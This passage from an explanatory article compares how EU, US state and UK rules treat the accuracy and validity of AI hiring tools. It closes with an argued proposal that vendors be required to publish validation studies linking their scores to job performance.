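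An employer that uses the tool must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the tool works, assign competent people to oversee it and tell applicants about it. The Act doesn't explicitly require the employer to compare scores with job performance. An employer can also take on the vendor's duties. If its recruiters tell a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés, the employer has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and may count as its provider.

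These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the regulation clarified a grace period for older systems. A product already on the market can generally stay exempt until its design changes significantly, so a vendor with weak evidence has a reason to launch before the deadline.

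Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using software that infers emotions at work from faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants. Legislators gave doubts about the science as one of their reasons for the ban. It doesn't cover software that infers personality from an interview transcript, although the evidence for a particular product may be no better.

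### What "accuracy" can mean

The EU AI Act's accuracy rule, printed in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, does not specify a measure of accuracy or a minimum level. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy.

Suppose recruiters advanced 100 of 1,000 past applicants. A vendor runs its tool on the same 1,000 people, and it recommends 120 of them, including 84 whom the recruiters had advanced. The vendor can now calculate three figures:

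| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: the share of the tool's choices that recruiters also chose | 84 / 120 | 70% |
| Recall: the share of recruiters' choices that the tool found | 84 / 100 | 84% |
| Overall agreement on all applicants | (84 + 864) / 1,000 | 94.8% |

All three are correct, and a vendor could advertise the last one as "95 percent accurate", but none of them shows whether the 84 people were good at the job.

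The Act gives a buyer some grounds for objecting. Under the European Commission's *Recital 74*, accuracy should be appropriate to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the vendor's claims in its sales material. A vendor that advertises a tool for finding future top performers should therefore struggle to defend an accuracy figure that measures only agreement with recruiters. If it promised only to match résumés with job descriptions, it could report how well the tool does that. Regulators haven't yet applied this reading to a hiring tool because the accuracy duty hasn't started.

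A European technical standard on accuracy and robustness may make the rule more precise. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists the standard as still in development. The standard is meant for AI systems in general, so it may not specify which outcome hiring vendors should predict.

Vendors of recruitment systems will have to enter their systems in a public EU database, together with the instructions for use, which contain the accuracy figures. Even poorly chosen figures could then be useful, because researchers could count how many vendors measured job performance at all.

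### Colorado repeals its law before it starts

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Employers would also have had to write impact assessments listing the metrics they used to evaluate a system's performance, though those metrics would not have had to relate to job performance.

On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act. The new law removes the earlier act's impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit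 by the AI company xAI delays it.

Colorado's new law covers software that materially influences important decisions, including hiring (Proskauer, *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*). Developers must document the software's intended uses. Employers must notify applicants in advance and explain an adverse decision within 30 days, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026).

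Applicants can correct inaccurate personal information, such as a wrong job title, and in some cases have a person reconsider the decision, but they have no right to see evidence that the score predicts anything. EPIC points out that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

### California, Illinois and New Jersey

California finalised two sets of AI regulations in 2025, as Ogletree Deakins notes. One, from the state's Civil Rights Council, took effect in October 2025. It applies California's discrimination law to automated hiring systems, requires employers to keep the systems' data for four years, and allows evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, to count in a lawsuit. Employers still don't have to show that a tool is job-related unless it has adverse impact. California's employment regulations also adopt the Uniform Guidelines, so the guidelines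 would not automatically stop applying under state law if the federal government withdrew them.

The second set comes from the state's privacy agency, and employers must comply with its rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Larger businesses that let software make hiring decisions without real human involvement must tell applicants in advance and generally let them opt out. An employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it uses the software only to assess people's ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

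This exemption is the closest any of these US rules comes to a validity requirement, because the obvious way to show that such a tool works is to compare its scores with job performance. But the employer doesn't have to publish a study, and it can avoid having to show that the tool works by letting rejected applicants appeal to a human reviewer or by involving a person in the original decision.

California's newest law on workplace software, SB 947, protects employees but not job applicants (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). It became law on 30 September 2026 and, from 1 July 2027, bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss an employee, with a $500 penalty per violation. An earlier version would also have restricted predictions about workers' behaviour in decisions that included hiring, but legislators removed that part. Governor Newsom had vetoed a previous bill,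 SB 7, which would have required employers to notify job applicants.

SB 947 also shows how little human review can involve. If an employer relies mainly on the software, a person must corroborate the result but may use the same data the software used. A manager could check a faulty score against the faulty record behind it, find that they agree and approve the dismissal.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must also disclose that they use AI. An older Illinois law on video interviews requires employers to explain how the AI works and get the applicant's consent before using it to analyse a recording, but they can comply even if the tool is useless.

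In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted disparate impact rules that expressly cover automated hiring tools. If a tool disadvantages a protected group, the employer must show that using it is necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose. Validity evidence would be a natural defence, but, as under federal law, the employer needs it only once there is a disparity.

### The federal attempt to override the states

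In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's law by name. Goodwin describes the administration's efforts as part of a wider concern about overregulation that led Colorado to rewrite the law. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* also mentions a federal legal challenge to the 2024 version.

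An executive order can't repeal a state statute. That would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit, and neither appears to have overridden these hiring rules as of 6 December 2026. The order may still influence state laws without a court ruling, because states can decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the risk.

### What the UK regulator found at vendors

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so hiring software falls mainly under data protection and equality law. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited developers of AI recruitment tools with their consent. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that the ICO made 296 recommendations, and that the companies accepted 97 percent in full and the rest in part. The audits did not cover emotion detection or generative AI.

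Most vendors had tested accuracy before launch and again later, but they tended to set their own targets. Some used only data points that correlated almost perfectly with the expected result, while others accepted slight correlations. The regulator does not say what the expected results were. Almost perfect correlations with job performance would be hard to believe, so the stricter vendors were probably predicting something easier, such as the marks a human assessor would give.

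One vendor had not formally tested its tool before launch and relied on it being "at least better than random". That standard is so low that a tool whose scores have a correlation of only 0.02 with job performance would meet it. If half of all applicants are suitable and the employer hires the top-scoring tenth, about 51 of every 100 people hired with such a tool would be suitable, compared with 50 if it hired at random. The ICO noted that the vendor's tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could change, and said the standard would usually be too low for software that makes decisions alone.

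Another vendor predicted whether a recruiter would advance a candidate to the next stage. The ICO cited the vendor as an example of good practice because it had carefully recorded its choices between accuracy and ease of explanation. This praise is not evidence that the candidates the vendor favoured did better work.

The ICO regulates whether companies use personal information lawfully and fairly, which includes statistical accuracy but does not require a validation study. *Thinking of using AI to assist recruitment?* (2024), its advice to buyers, suggests setting accuracy and bias targets in the contract. A buyer could include a minimum correlation between the tool's scores and job performance, though the ICO doesn't tell buyers to do this.

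According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, UK law prohibited fully automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, until February 2026, and now allows them with safeguards and a right to challenge them. The ICO says many employers will need more safeguards than they seem to have. A successful challenge may get one applicant reconsidered, but it doesn't require the employer to check whether the score works for everyone else.

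### The UK government's buying guidance

*Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), guidance from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says in its section on "accuracy and scientific validity" that suppliers should be able to give buyers evidence for their claims. The guidance isn't binding. It suggests that buyers request impact assessments, risk assessments, data protection assessments and model cards, which are developers' summaries of how a model works and performs. It doesn't mention a study of how scores relate to job performance.

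In one of the guidance's examples, a company is buying software to transcribe interviews. The supplier claims 97 percent accuracy for native English speakers, then tests the software on recordings of both native and non-native speakers and gets 95 percent. The company goes ahead because its standard for human transcribers is 90 percent. This is a sensible test because anyone can check a transcript against the recording. In another example, the "model performance" of a tool that ranks candidates drops by 20 percent, but the guidance doesn't explain what the company measured, so a buyer who copied this example could monitor a meaningless number for years.

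In an annex, the department warns that many psychometric tests, "whether AI-driven or not", lack scientific validity and may produce arbitrary recommendations. This warning is too broad if it includes established ability tests, which have decades of supporting evidence, but it is fair for a new product with no published study.

The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation wrote in *Helping recruiters to innovate responsibly with data driven tools* (2021) that recruitment teams often lack the specialist knowledge to assess new technology, and that there was a growing need for independent validation. Buyers in the UK can pay for this validation but are not required to.

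### The rules side by side

| Law | Who must act | What they must show | To whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Mainly the vendor | Accuracy on a measure it chooses, data checks, documentation, provision for oversight | Buyers, authorities and, in part, the public | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Vendor and employer | Intended uses, notice, reasons for an adverse decision | Employers and applicants | Up to $20,000 per violation |
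| California discrimination rules | Employer and its agents | Job-relatedness, if there is adverse impact | State agency or court | Damages |
| California privacy rules, from 1 January 2027 | Larger employers | Notice and an opt-out, or grounds for an exemption | Applicants and the privacy agency | About $8,000 per intentional violation |
| Illinois | Employer | Use of AI, and no discriminatory effect | Applicants, state agency or court | Damages and civil penalties |
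| New Jersey | Employer | Necessity, if there is a disparity | State agency or court | Damages and civil penalties |
| UK data protection law | Vendor and employer | Fair and sufficiently accurate use of data, with safeguards | Applicants and the ICO | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

New York City's bias audit law requires audits to report selection rates. In Europe, a vendor can be fined millions for failing to document a tool, but the vendor can comply fully even if no one has ever compared the tool's results with anyone's job performance.

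### A duty to publish validity evidence

A legislature could require every vendor that sells a score for choosing applicants to publish its validation studies. For each study, the vendor would state the job, the product version, the number of people, the outcome measured and the uncorrected correlation. A vendor without a study would have to say so. The law wouldn't need to set a minimum correlation, because buyers could decide whether a correlation of 0.15 was worth paying for.

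Such a rule would help vendors that already do the research, because their competitors could no longer gain by staying silent. It would also cover applicants whom discrimination law doesn't help.

Small vendors could object that a validation study would take them too long. To have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, a study needs 194 people with performance records. A start-up whose customers each hire 20 people a year would need about ten customers and would then have to wait a year. A large competitor could finish sooner and might welcome a rule that kept newcomers out. Colorado's experience suggests that such objections matter politically. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry warned that the 2024 law would cause companies to avoid doing business in the state. That law didn't require a validation study, so a rule that did would probably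 meet stronger resistance.

The objection is strong against a rule that bans sales until a study is complete, but weak against one that lets a new company state that it has no study yet, because making that statement costs almost nothing.

Trade secrets are a better reason for limiting what vendors publish than for letting them publish nothing. A competitor can't rebuild a model from the correlation between its scores and the sales of 300 shop assistants. It might learn more from the full list of variables, and applicants could cheat if they saw the test questions and scoring guide. A customer may also want to keep its staff's performance private. The EU's rules address much of this by letting the authorities see the technical file and giving buyers a shorter set of instructions.

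The hardest objection to requiring disclosure for hiring software is that nobody has to publish how well recruiters' judgments predict performance. If the law burdens only software, some employers will go back to skimming résumés. The Uniform Guidelines do cover interviews and other human judgments when they have adverse impact, and a vendor's mistake can affect applicants at many employers at once, but neither point helps an applicant whom a careless recruiter rejects. Legislators could reduce the imbalance by requiring companies that sell any selection method, including paper tests and interview systems, to publish how well the method predicts performance, while leaving employers free to choose which methods to use.

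A badly written rule could also produce numbers as uninformative as some bias audits. Vendors could choose an outcome that is easy to predict, publish a heavily corrected correlation or test a version they no longer sell. A fixed reporting format would prevent some of this. Requiring vendors to register each study before it starts, as researchers must for most drug trials, would make failed studies harder to hide. Someone would still have to check the reports, because New York City's record shows that requiring publication achieves little without enforcement.

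Vendors would also need their customers' help, because employers hold the performance ratings and some contracts deny vendors access to applicants' data. The law could let a vendor answer "no study" only until its tool had scored, say, 100,000 applicants. If employers hired one in a hundred of them and agreed to share their ratings, the vendor would have ratings for about 1,000 people, more than enough for a study.
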